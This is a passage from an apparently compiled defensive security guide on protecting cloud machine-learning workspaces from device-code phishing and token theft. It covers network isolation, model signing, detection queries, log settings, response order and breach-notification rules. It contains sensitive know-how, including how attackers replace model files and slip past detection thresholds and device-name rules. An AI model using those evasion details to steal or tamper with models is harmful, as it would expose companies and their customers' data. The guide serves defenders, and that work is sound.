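Microsoft says the first compute resource can take about 30 minutes to create because Azure builds the network at the same time. The first rule that names a website adds about ten minutes and brings charges for Azure Firewall. In an existing workspace, the team must delete and recreate every compute instance, cluster and managed endpoint, and there is no supported way to migrate them. The team can't turn the managed network off or switch from approved destinations back to open internet access, so it should try the stricter mode in a new workspace first.

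Those figures cover set-up but not the time engineers lose later when a package won't install. The team can estimate that time during a trial by counting blocked requests and recording how long each takes to resolve. It should also check whether it trains models on attached virtual machines or Kubernetes clusters, because the managed network doesn't support them.

### What remains readable

Each row of the table includes the measures in the rows above it. The table applies to a thief who has Marta's tokens but is outside the company's network, and to a cluster whose identity can read experiments and recordings but not released models.

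| Measure added | Voice-login files | Captions experiments | Released captions models | Customers' recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with a lasting key | Yes, with a lasting key | Yes, with a lasting key | Yes |
| One workspace per project | No | Yes, with a lasting key | Yes, with a lasting key | Captions recordings only |
| Temporary access | No | Yes, with a lasting key | While her role is active | While her role is active, or through a job |
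| No shared keys | No | Until tokens and signed links expire | While her role is active | While her role is active, or through a job |
| Private network | No | Through a job | Through a job run as Marta while her role is active | Through a job |
| Approved destinations only | No | No, unless an approved destination accepts uploads | The same | The same |

The last row has two exceptions. A thief might get small amounts of text out in a job's tags, which Resource Manager returns over the internet, but not a 14 GB model. A thief who controls Marta's laptop through malware can also use her VPN connection. The private network then gives no protection, and the earlier measures matter most.

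### AWS and Google Cloud

On AWS, administrators can limit both the engineer's permission set and the execution role that her notebooks and jobs use. AWS's *Define customized permissions in minutes with Amazon SageMaker Role Manager* describes a tool that builds execution roles from ready-made permissions for common tasks and includes a data scientist profile. The tool saves time, but the administrator still has to restrict the role to the project's S3 storage. The administrator should also find and delete long-lived access keys, which are the AWS counterpart to a saved storage key.

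For Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson recommend giving each service account access only to its own pipeline, turning off external addresses and using VPC Service Controls. VPC Service Controls restrict access and can also stop data from being copied to a project outside a chosen boundary, so they serve some of the same purposes as both the private network and the outbound rules on Azure.

### Protecting models from replacement

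A thief may also try to replace a model, as in Hawkins's Azure attack. The simplest protection is to let only the release pipeline's identity write to the storage account for released models. Marta can then activate a role that reads the models, but neither she nor a thief can use that role to change them.

Orca Security recommends immutability policies for important scripts. These policies prevent anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period, and they suit released models too. Orca also recommends versioning, which keeps earlier copies so a team can restore a file after an unwanted change.

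#### Signed models

Hawkins recommends checking models for tampering, and digital signatures are a strong way to do this. The release pipeline calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Before loading the model, the deployment machine recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker has changed even one byte of a listed file, the check fails and the machine should refuse to load the model.

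The private key has to be kept where engineers' accounts can't use it. If Marta can fetch it from a key vault or edit the pipeline that signs models, a thief with her access can sign a malicious model. Signing also fails if the deployment machine logs a bad signature without blocking the model, or if the list covers the weights but not the scripts beside them.

A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the model since it was signed. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the pipeline would still sign the resulting model. Patel and colleagues describe an approval stage before deployment that combines automated tests with human review. The pipeline should sign only models that have passed this stage.

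#### File formats that don't run code

Saving weights as safetensors instead of pickle removes the easiest way to hide code in a model file. The deployment machine must also refuse pickle files. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the safetensors file with a pickle file, and the machine would load it.

An attacker who edits the list of required software in an MLflow model's folder could make the deployment machine install a malicious package. Some models also come with their own Python code, which an attacker could change. The signature should therefore cover the whole folder, and the machine should install packages only from the company's approved store.

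Some older models exist only as pickle files, and converting them may mean rewriting the code that uses them. Until they are converted, the company can check each file's signature before loading it, and load it only on a machine with few permissions and no open internet access.

None of this protects notebooks. Marta needs write access to the shared notebook folder, so a thief with her tokens could still tamper with a colleague's notebook. Keeping each workspace small limits how many colleagues are exposed. Turning off single sign-on on compute instances, as Orca Security advises, makes it harder for code added to a notebook to use a colleague's permissions.

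## Detecting a stolen token and responding to it

An attacker who gets past the earlier defences leaves traces in two sets of logs. Entra ID's logs record the device code sign-in, the later use of the tokens and any device the attacker registers. The workspace and storage logs record somebody listing models and then reading their files. Machine-learning engineers routinely use device codes and download models, so a security team usually needs entries from both sets to tell theft from normal work.

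### Signs in the identity logs

The sign-in logs mark device code sign-ins and record the IP address of each one. In the attacks Huntress tracked in November 2026, the sign-in usually came through a residential proxy, which looks like a home connection. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker then used the tokens from a different address in another country, with a script instead of a browser.

An engineer's legitimate sign-in can produce nearly the same pattern, as when she approves it on her laptop in Leeds and the tokens go to a server in Virginia that runs a Python script. newton-paul.pages.dev, a site with searches for sign-in logs, suggests also checking which application asked for access, whether the organisation manages the device, how Entra ID rated the risk, and whether the user had just clicked a link in an email. The device check is less useful here because organisations rarely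 manage training servers the way they manage laptops. Often the quickest check is to ask the engineer whether she has just run a sign-in command. The analyst should ask by phone, since an attacker with her tokens may be reading her mail and chats.

A new device is a stronger sign, because most engineers register one only every few years. *Entra ID Unusual Cloud Device Registration*, a detection rule from the monitoring-software vendor Elastic, looks in the audit log for somebody adding a device and Entra ID then linking it to a user. To reduce false alarms, the rule also requires the Windows version and the style of device name that a common attack toolkit uses by default. Wiz's *How to Spot and Stop Rogue Device Joins* explains that many attackers relied on the same open-source toolkit, whose automation left consistent traces.

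Attackers can change those defaults. Elastic's rule expects names that begin with "DESKTOP-", but most of the devices in the November attacks had names beginning with "MH-", so the rule as written would have missed them. Elastic's *Entra ID Device Registration with ROADtools Default OS Build* also warns that old Windows 10 machines and authorised security tests can cause false alarms.

Elastic's rule *Entra ID RT to PRT Transition from Same User and Device* depends less on names. It flags a sign-in with an ordinary refresh token through Microsoft's authentication broker when a sign-in with a primary refresh token follows from the same device within an hour. Storm-2372 gained lasting access this way. The rule runs every 30 minutes, which is often enough to catch a returning attacker but not to stop a two-minute download.

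### Logs to switch on

The identity logs exist from the start, but most of the logs that record file access don't.

| Log | What it records | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID sign-in logs, for people and for background refreshes | Device code use and later use of the tokens | On, but kept for only 30 days |
| Entra ID audit log | New devices and changes to accounts | On, but kept for only 30 days |
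| Azure activity log | Changes made through Resource Manager, and requests for storage account keys | On, kept for 90 days |
| Workspace logs | Who read which models and datastores | Off until an administrator creates a diagnostic setting |
| Storage logs | Reads and writes of individual files | Off until an administrator creates a diagnostic setting for each account |
| AWS CloudTrail data events | Reads and writes of files in S3 | Off |
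| Google Cloud Data Access audit logs | Reads of models and files | Off for most services |

Blobs and shared folders have separate storage logs. A team that turns on only the blob log will see someone copying model weights, but not someone reading passwords in notebooks stored in the shared folders.

Storage logs can also grow large. A training job that reads a million images 50 times produces 50 GB of logs if each read adds an entry of about 1 KB. An administrator may switch the log off to save money. It is better to keep released models and confidential recordings in separate accounts, as the previous section recommends, and log every read there. Few people read those files, so the log stays small.

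Collecting the logs doesn't guarantee an alert. Foster's *Your Device Code Phishing Detection Probably Doesn’t Work* describes organisations that missed attacks despite having the right data and sound detection rules. The rules looked for fields that their import process hadn't delivered to Splunk, a log-search program. Such a rule produces no errors or alerts, which looks the same as having no attacks. The team can test for this by starting a device code sign-in with a test account, downloading a harmless model and checking that each action triggers an alert.

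### IBM's queries for Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker

In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of machine-learning platforms. Hawkins has since published several. According to the slides for Hawkins's conference talk, the rules for Azure Machine Learning cover reconnaissance, theft and poisoning of both datasets and models. The rules for SageMaker cover model theft, model poisoning and the attack that changes a notebook machine's start-up script.

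The Azure query for model poisoning joins three logs:

1. The model log, for somebody reading an entry in the registry.
2. The datastore log, for somebody looking up where the files are.
3. The blob log, for somebody downloading a file and uploading one.

Hawkins joins the entries by subscription and resource group to identify the account, the replaced files, and the model and datastore they belong to. Joining by user name would find nothing when a thief uses a saved storage key, because the blob log then contains no user name.

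The query also matches ordinary work. An engineer who retrains a model reads its entry, looks up the datastore, downloads the old files and uploads new ones. On a shared development account, the query might match dozens of times a day. It works much better on an account where only the release pipeline may write, because any upload by another identity is worth investigating immediately.

The query can also miss a replaced file because it looks only for the operation that uploads a file in a single request. Programs often upload large files in blocks, which Azure logs under other operation names. A team with models of several gigabytes should add those operations to the query. A thief who already knows where the files are can skip the registry, which leaves no entry in the model log for the query to join.

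For SageMaker, Hawkins looks for a single identity that lists the models, opens a model's description, checks the storage bucket's version settings and downloads a file, all from one IP address within 24 hours. The query for poisoning adds an upload. These queries are more specific than the Azure join, but easier to avoid. They miss an attacker who lists the models on Monday and downloads one on Wednesday, or who changes proxy between the two steps. They also find nothing if CloudTrail isn't recording file access.

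An administrator needs to turn on an MLflow server's web access log when starting the server. Hawkins searches that log for requests that list model versions or fetch model files. Hawkins also searches it for the name of IBM's own tool, though only a careless attacker would leave that name in place.

Ready-made queries need to be checked before use. Microsoft's *Queries for the AmlModelsEvent table* includes a sample described as finding the top 100 users who accessed models. The query returns up to 100 log entries in no particular order and doesn't count each user's accesses, so one busy engineer could account for all 100 entries.

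#### Alerts on large downloads

A simpler approach is to look for large downloads. KQL Search's *HUNT 03 Storage Blob Exfiltration* flags any address that makes more than 500 reads or downloads more than 1 GB in an hour. A thief copying a 14 GB model at 1 gigabit per second would pass the 1 GB threshold after eight seconds, but could stay just under it by spreading the download over a little more than 14 hours. A 50 MB fraud-detection model is too small to reach the threshold at any speed.

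The query also counts only reads with status code 200. Download programs often fetch large files in parts, and servers answer a request for part of a file with 206. Unless the query counts 206 as well, it could miss the downloads it is meant to find. Training jobs can exceed both limits all day, so the team should set separate limits for the clusters' addresses and for everyone else.

### False alarms among engineers

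Suppose a company's engineers make 40 legitimate device code sign-ins a day, and an attacker phishes one engineer every 90 days. An alert on every device code sign-in produces 40 × 90 = 3,600 false alarms for each real attack. At ten minutes per alert, checking the false alarms takes 600 hours over the 90 days, or more than six and a half hours a day. After a few weeks, the analysts will close these alerts unread, including the one for the real attack.

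Blocking device code sign-in removes most of the false alarms as well as most of the risk:

| Device code sign-in | Legitimate sign-ins a day | False alarms in 90 days | Time to check them | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed for everyone | 40 | 3,600 | 600 hours | 1 in 3,601 |
| Blocked for users who make 90% of the sign-ins | 4 | 360 | 60 hours | 1 in 361 |
| Allowed for one old tool, used every third day | 1 every 3 days | 30 | 5 hours | 1 in 31 |

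The table assumes one attack per period and an alert on sign-in attempts that Entra ID blocks as well as those that succeed. Blocked attempts are worth checking because some come from people who have just received a phishing message that their colleagues may have received too, though others come from engineers who forgot the new rule.

A company that hasn't finished blocking device code sign-ins can combine signals. If one in 20 legitimate sign-ins involves a server in another country, alerting only when a sign-in involves both a device code and a change of country produces 180 false alarms in 90 days instead of 3,600. Requiring a new device to be registered within the hour would leave almost no false alarms, but would miss every attacker who doesn't register one. Hawkins's attacks on Azure Machine Learning didn't need a registered device, so a team shouldn't make registration a condition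 of every alert. A reasonable compromise is to send an analyst all new-device alerts immediately, but change-of-country alerts only when they involve engineers who can open released models.

Lists of malicious IP addresses are of limited help. According to ThreatRoundup, the attackers in November used each residential proxy address against at most two victims. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) recommends looking instead for clusters of successful sign-ins from unusual hosting providers, especially when they involve device codes or several accounts.

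### The rogue devices of November 2026

On 3 December 2026, Huntress attributed the 468 rogue devices mentioned earlier, registered at 305 organisations, to three operations. Nexo Causal's *Campanha de phishing por código de dispositivo instala equipamentos falsos* (2026) adds that the attacker registered 276 of them at 168 organisations on the working days of the first two weeks, about 28 a day. Attackers seem to have wanted documents and mail from OneDrive, SharePoint and Exchange. None of the reports mentions machine-learning workspaces.

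The devices were easy to recognise. ThreatRoundup reports that most had a name made of "MH-" and 16 hexadecimal characters, were listed as running a version of Windows 10 that has been out of support since 2021, and had no hardware identifiers. The attackers also reused names, including one that appeared at 24 organisations. An administrator can search the audit log for these features in a few minutes. Finding none is weaker evidence that no token was stolen, because Huntress published the pattern and the attackers can read it and change it.

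The attackers registered an average of 1.4 devices per identity, so a responder who finds one rogue device should look for another.

Microsoft Defender XDR, which detects attacks across an organisation, has an alert for sessions compromised by device code phishing. Huntress could check 47 victims for this alert and found it for 25 of them (53%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 67%, and organisations that employ Huntress may differ from others. The alert deserves an urgent response, but a team that relied on it alone would have missed nearly half of these victims.

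### Whether a password reset ends the access

Under Microsoft's revocation rules, only some stolen tokens survive a password reset, depending on how the user signed in. Security companies often give the broader warning that stolen tokens survive a reset, and KBY Technologies' *Device Code Phishing* (2026) opens its account of the November attacks with it.

| What the attacker holds | After a password reset | After an administrator revokes the user's sessions |
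|---|---|---|
| Refresh token from a sign-in with a password | Stops working | Stops working |
| Refresh token from a sign-in without a password, such as with a passkey | Keeps working | Stops working |
| Refresh token held by a web application's server | Keeps working | Stops working |
| Primary refresh token on a device registered with a phished token | Keeps working, according to Huntress | Remove the device as well |
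| Access token for Azure Storage | Works until it expires | Works until it expires |
| Saved storage key | Keeps working | Keeps working |

Resetting an engineer's password should therefore cancel the attacker's refresh token if she typed that password during the phishing, but it does not cancel the token if she used a passkey. If she was already signed in and did not enter a password or use a passkey, the effect of a reset presumably depends on how she originally signed in. Moving engineers to passkeys is good practice, but an organisation that has done so can expect a password reset to do very little against this attack. Password expiry does not cancel any tokens.

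The same distinction applies to primary refresh tokens. CTHFM's *Primary Refresh Tokens*, a guide for investigators of Azure attacks, lists a password change among the events that invalidate a primary refresh token. That doesn't apply to the November attackers' primary refresh tokens, because the attackers obtained them using phished tokens.

In an emergency, the team won't have time to work out which kind of token the attacker holds, so it should always revoke the sessions and reset the password as well.

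### The order of response

Several of these steps can be undone if the team takes them in the wrong order. According to Microsoft's *Revoke-EntraUserAllRefreshToken*, revocation sets a cut-off time on the user's account. Entra ID then rejects refresh tokens issued before that time, but not those issued after it. The team therefore has to block the attacker's ways of getting new tokens before it sets the cut-off, or at the same time.

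#### Remove rogue devices

ThreatRoundup advises deleting rogue devices before revoking sessions or resetting credentials. Microsoft's emergency guide instead recommends disabling the user's account, then revoking the refresh tokens, then disabling the devices. While the account is disabled, nobody can get a new token for it, so the order of the later steps matters less, but the team must remove the rogue device before re-enabling the account. If the team leaves the account enabled so the engineer can keep working, it must remove the device first.

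The team should record the device's name, identifiers and registration time before deleting it, because the entry may be the best evidence of how the attacker got in. Disabling the device first gives the team time to do this. Microsoft's automatic response to a device added by an attacker likewise disables it, and also revokes the user's sessions. In August 2026, Microsoft appears to have removed a statement that disabling the device also revokes its existing refresh tokens (*Identity Protection Policies*, 2026). Microsoft now says only that the device can't get new ones, so disabling it doesn't replace the next step.

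#### Revoke the sessions

An administrator can disable an account and revoke its sessions from the user's page in the Entra admin centre, as the *Users Revoke Access* (2026) update describes. Disabling all of a user's registered devices still requires a short PowerShell script. These actions require specific administrator roles, which someone on duty should be able to activate at night without waiting for approval.

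IBM recommends preparing a Conditional Access policy that blocks all access and assigning no users to it. During an incident, the team adds the victim to the policy, and Entra ID then refuses to renew the victim's tokens.

*Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that revocation doesn't cancel access tokens. An attacker may therefore still have access to Azure Storage for up to 90 minutes, as in the exposure formula given earlier. If the storage log shows that a copy is still running, the team should first block outside addresses at the storage account's firewall. This also interrupts colleagues who work from outside.

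Microsoft also warns that Entra ID can't end a session issued by another application. If the engineer's account gives access to GitHub or an MLflow server, an administrator has to sign her out there separately.

#### Reset the credentials

The attacker may have found the engineer's password in a notebook or the mailbox, so the team should reset it. They should also check the account for authentication methods the engineer doesn't recognise, because an attacker who has added a phone number can use it to sign in again. Elastic also advises looking for new owners, application registrations and application credentials. If the company synchronises passwords from its own Active Directory servers, Microsoft recommends resetting the password there twice, because delays in copying the new one can leave the old one usable.

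Revoking the sessions again at this point takes a few seconds and covers anything the attacker obtained in between.

#### Replace storage keys and notebook secrets

A storage account has two keys, and the team has to replace both. Replacing them also disables any signed links made with the old keys. Someone then has to give the workspace the new storage key, or its jobs will fail. User delegation links depend on a different key, which an administrator can revoke on the storage account.

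An attacker who still holds a working access token for Azure Resource Manager can fetch the replacement key as easily as the original. The team should therefore replace the keys immediately and again once the last access token has expired. A company that has turned off shared keys, as the previous section recommends, can skip both replacements.

Next, the team should change the passwords stored in notebooks, including those in colleagues' notebooks and in the saved output below the code. It should start with the passwords that open production databases and other model servers. It should also stop any jobs, schedules and machines that nobody recognises. A job the attacker submitted runs under the cluster's identity, so it continues after the team disables the engineer's account.

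### One incident as a timeline

Suppose the block on device codes doesn't yet apply to Marta, the speech-recognition engineer. Her workspace still uses a saved storage key, her company has switched on all the logs listed above, and the attacker has a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

| Time on Tuesday | What happens | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Marta enters a code to join what she thinks is a meeting | Sign-in log, as a device code sign-in |
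| 09:01 | The attacker's program collects the tokens | Sign-in log, from another country |
| 09:03 | The program registers a device in her name | Audit log |
| 09:10 | The attacker lists 60 models | Workspace log |
| 09:12 | The attacker fetches the default datastore's key | Workspace log or activity log; the company should test which |
| 09:13 to 09:15 | The attacker copies a 14 GB model | Blob log, with an address but no name |
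| 09:20 to 09:52 | The attacker copies 240 GB of customers' recordings | Blob log, in Marta's name |
| 09:35 | An alert reports the new device | The analysts' queue |
| 10:05 | An analyst opens the alert and phones Marta | |
| 10:15 | The team disables the device and the account, and revokes the sessions | Audit log |
| 10:30 | The team replaces both storage keys | Activity log |
| 11:45 | The attacker's last access token expires | |
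| 11:50 | The team replaces the keys again | Activity log |
| 14:00 | The team confirms that somebody read the recordings | |

The speed of the first minutes is realistic. eSentire's *GhostCode* describes a phishing kit that takes over Microsoft 365 accounts in under 80 seconds.

No response to the alert could have saved the model, because the attacker had copied it 20 minutes earlier. Some of the recordings could still have been saved. At 09:35 the attacker was 15 minutes into the 32-minute copy, so roughly 112 GB had left and 128 GB had not. An analyst who opened the alert at once, checked the storage log and closed the firewall by 09:40 could have saved about 90 GB. Revoking Marta's sessions at 09:40 would have saved none of it, because the attacker's storage token was still valid.

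The half-hour wait in the queue therefore did the company more harm than any weakness in its rules. The most useful change would be to have the device alert trigger a phone call to somebody.

### Establishing what was read and what changed

The team first collects every IP address the attacker used from the sign-in logs and searches the storage logs for them. This search also finds reads made with the saved key, which are logged without a user name. The team then looks for other reads made with the key during the same period, since the attacker may have downloaded the data through a different proxy. Reads from an unfamiliar hosting company are harder to explain than reads from a training cluster.

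The blob log records how many bytes the storage account sent for each request. If the total equals the full size of a file, the team should assume that the attacker has a complete copy. If the total is a tenth of the file's size, the attacker may have looked only at the beginning, though a tenth of a customer database is still a serious loss.

The team checks the released models by verifying their signatures or comparing each file's checksum with one recorded where the attacker couldn't change it. A file's modification date or an upload in the blob log can reveal a replacement, but without a trusted checksum it is safer to restore the model from a backup made before 09:00. Nobody should deploy or restart a model until the check is complete, since that could run the attacker's code.

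Notebooks, job scripts and training data need the same check. They change every day, so checksums are less useful, and the team may have to compare each file with the copy in the company's code repository. The safest training data for the next run is the version from before the theft.

#### Questions the logs can't answer

A storage log can show that a file left the account, but not whether the attacker kept it, sold it or trained another model on it. It also doesn't always show who took the file. If an engineer and an attacker both used the saved key through the same company VPN, their log entries look alike.

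Theft is harder to detect when the attacker submits a job to read the file. The storage log records an ordinary read by the cluster's identity, and only a firewall log or the job's own records might show that the job sent the file elsewhere. A preview on the workspace's website can also appear in the storage log under the workspace's identity.

Some gaps in the logs can't be filled later. If the company turns on storage logs on Wednesday, they won't cover Tuesday. If it discovers the theft after 60 days but keeps sign-in logs for only 30, it may never learn when the attacker first got in. Finding no reads for a period without logging is not evidence that the files are safe, so the report to management should distinguish "we found no reads" from "we could not have seen any".

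### When a stolen dataset has to be reported

Whether a company has a duty to notify usually depends on what was in the data and where the people it describes live. The company should therefore know what each dataset contains before an incident, because finding out afterwards can use up most of the time the law allows for notification.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unauthorised access to personal data is a breach even if nobody can prove that the attacker kept a copy. The organisation responsible for the data must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. European regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. In Marta's case that is 14:00 on Tuesday at the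 latest, so the notice is due by 14:00 on Friday. The company can send what it knows by then and add details later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring organisations to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, so the company's lawyers should check the current text.

A company that trains models on its customers' data often only processes that data on their behalf. In that case, the regulation requires the company to tell those customers about the breach without undue delay, and the customers decide whether to notify the regulator.

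Every US state has its own breach notification law, and many apply only to listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number. One state's law might cover recordings of somebody ordering a taxi while another's does not. Health providers, insurers and the companies that handle health data for them come under federal rules that generally require notice to affected people within 60 days of discovering the breach.

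The exception that many of these laws make for encrypted data rarely helps here. Azure encrypts the files on its disks but decrypts them for anyone who presents a valid token or key, so the attacker received readable recordings.

The theft of a model that contains no personal data usually creates no duty under privacy law. A listed company in the United States may still have to disclose the theft to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, and a contract with a customer or data supplier may require notice of any breach. A model can contain personal data if it has memorised some of its training records and can be made to repeat them. The team should test a stolen speech or language model for this before telling the lawyers that no personal data was taken.
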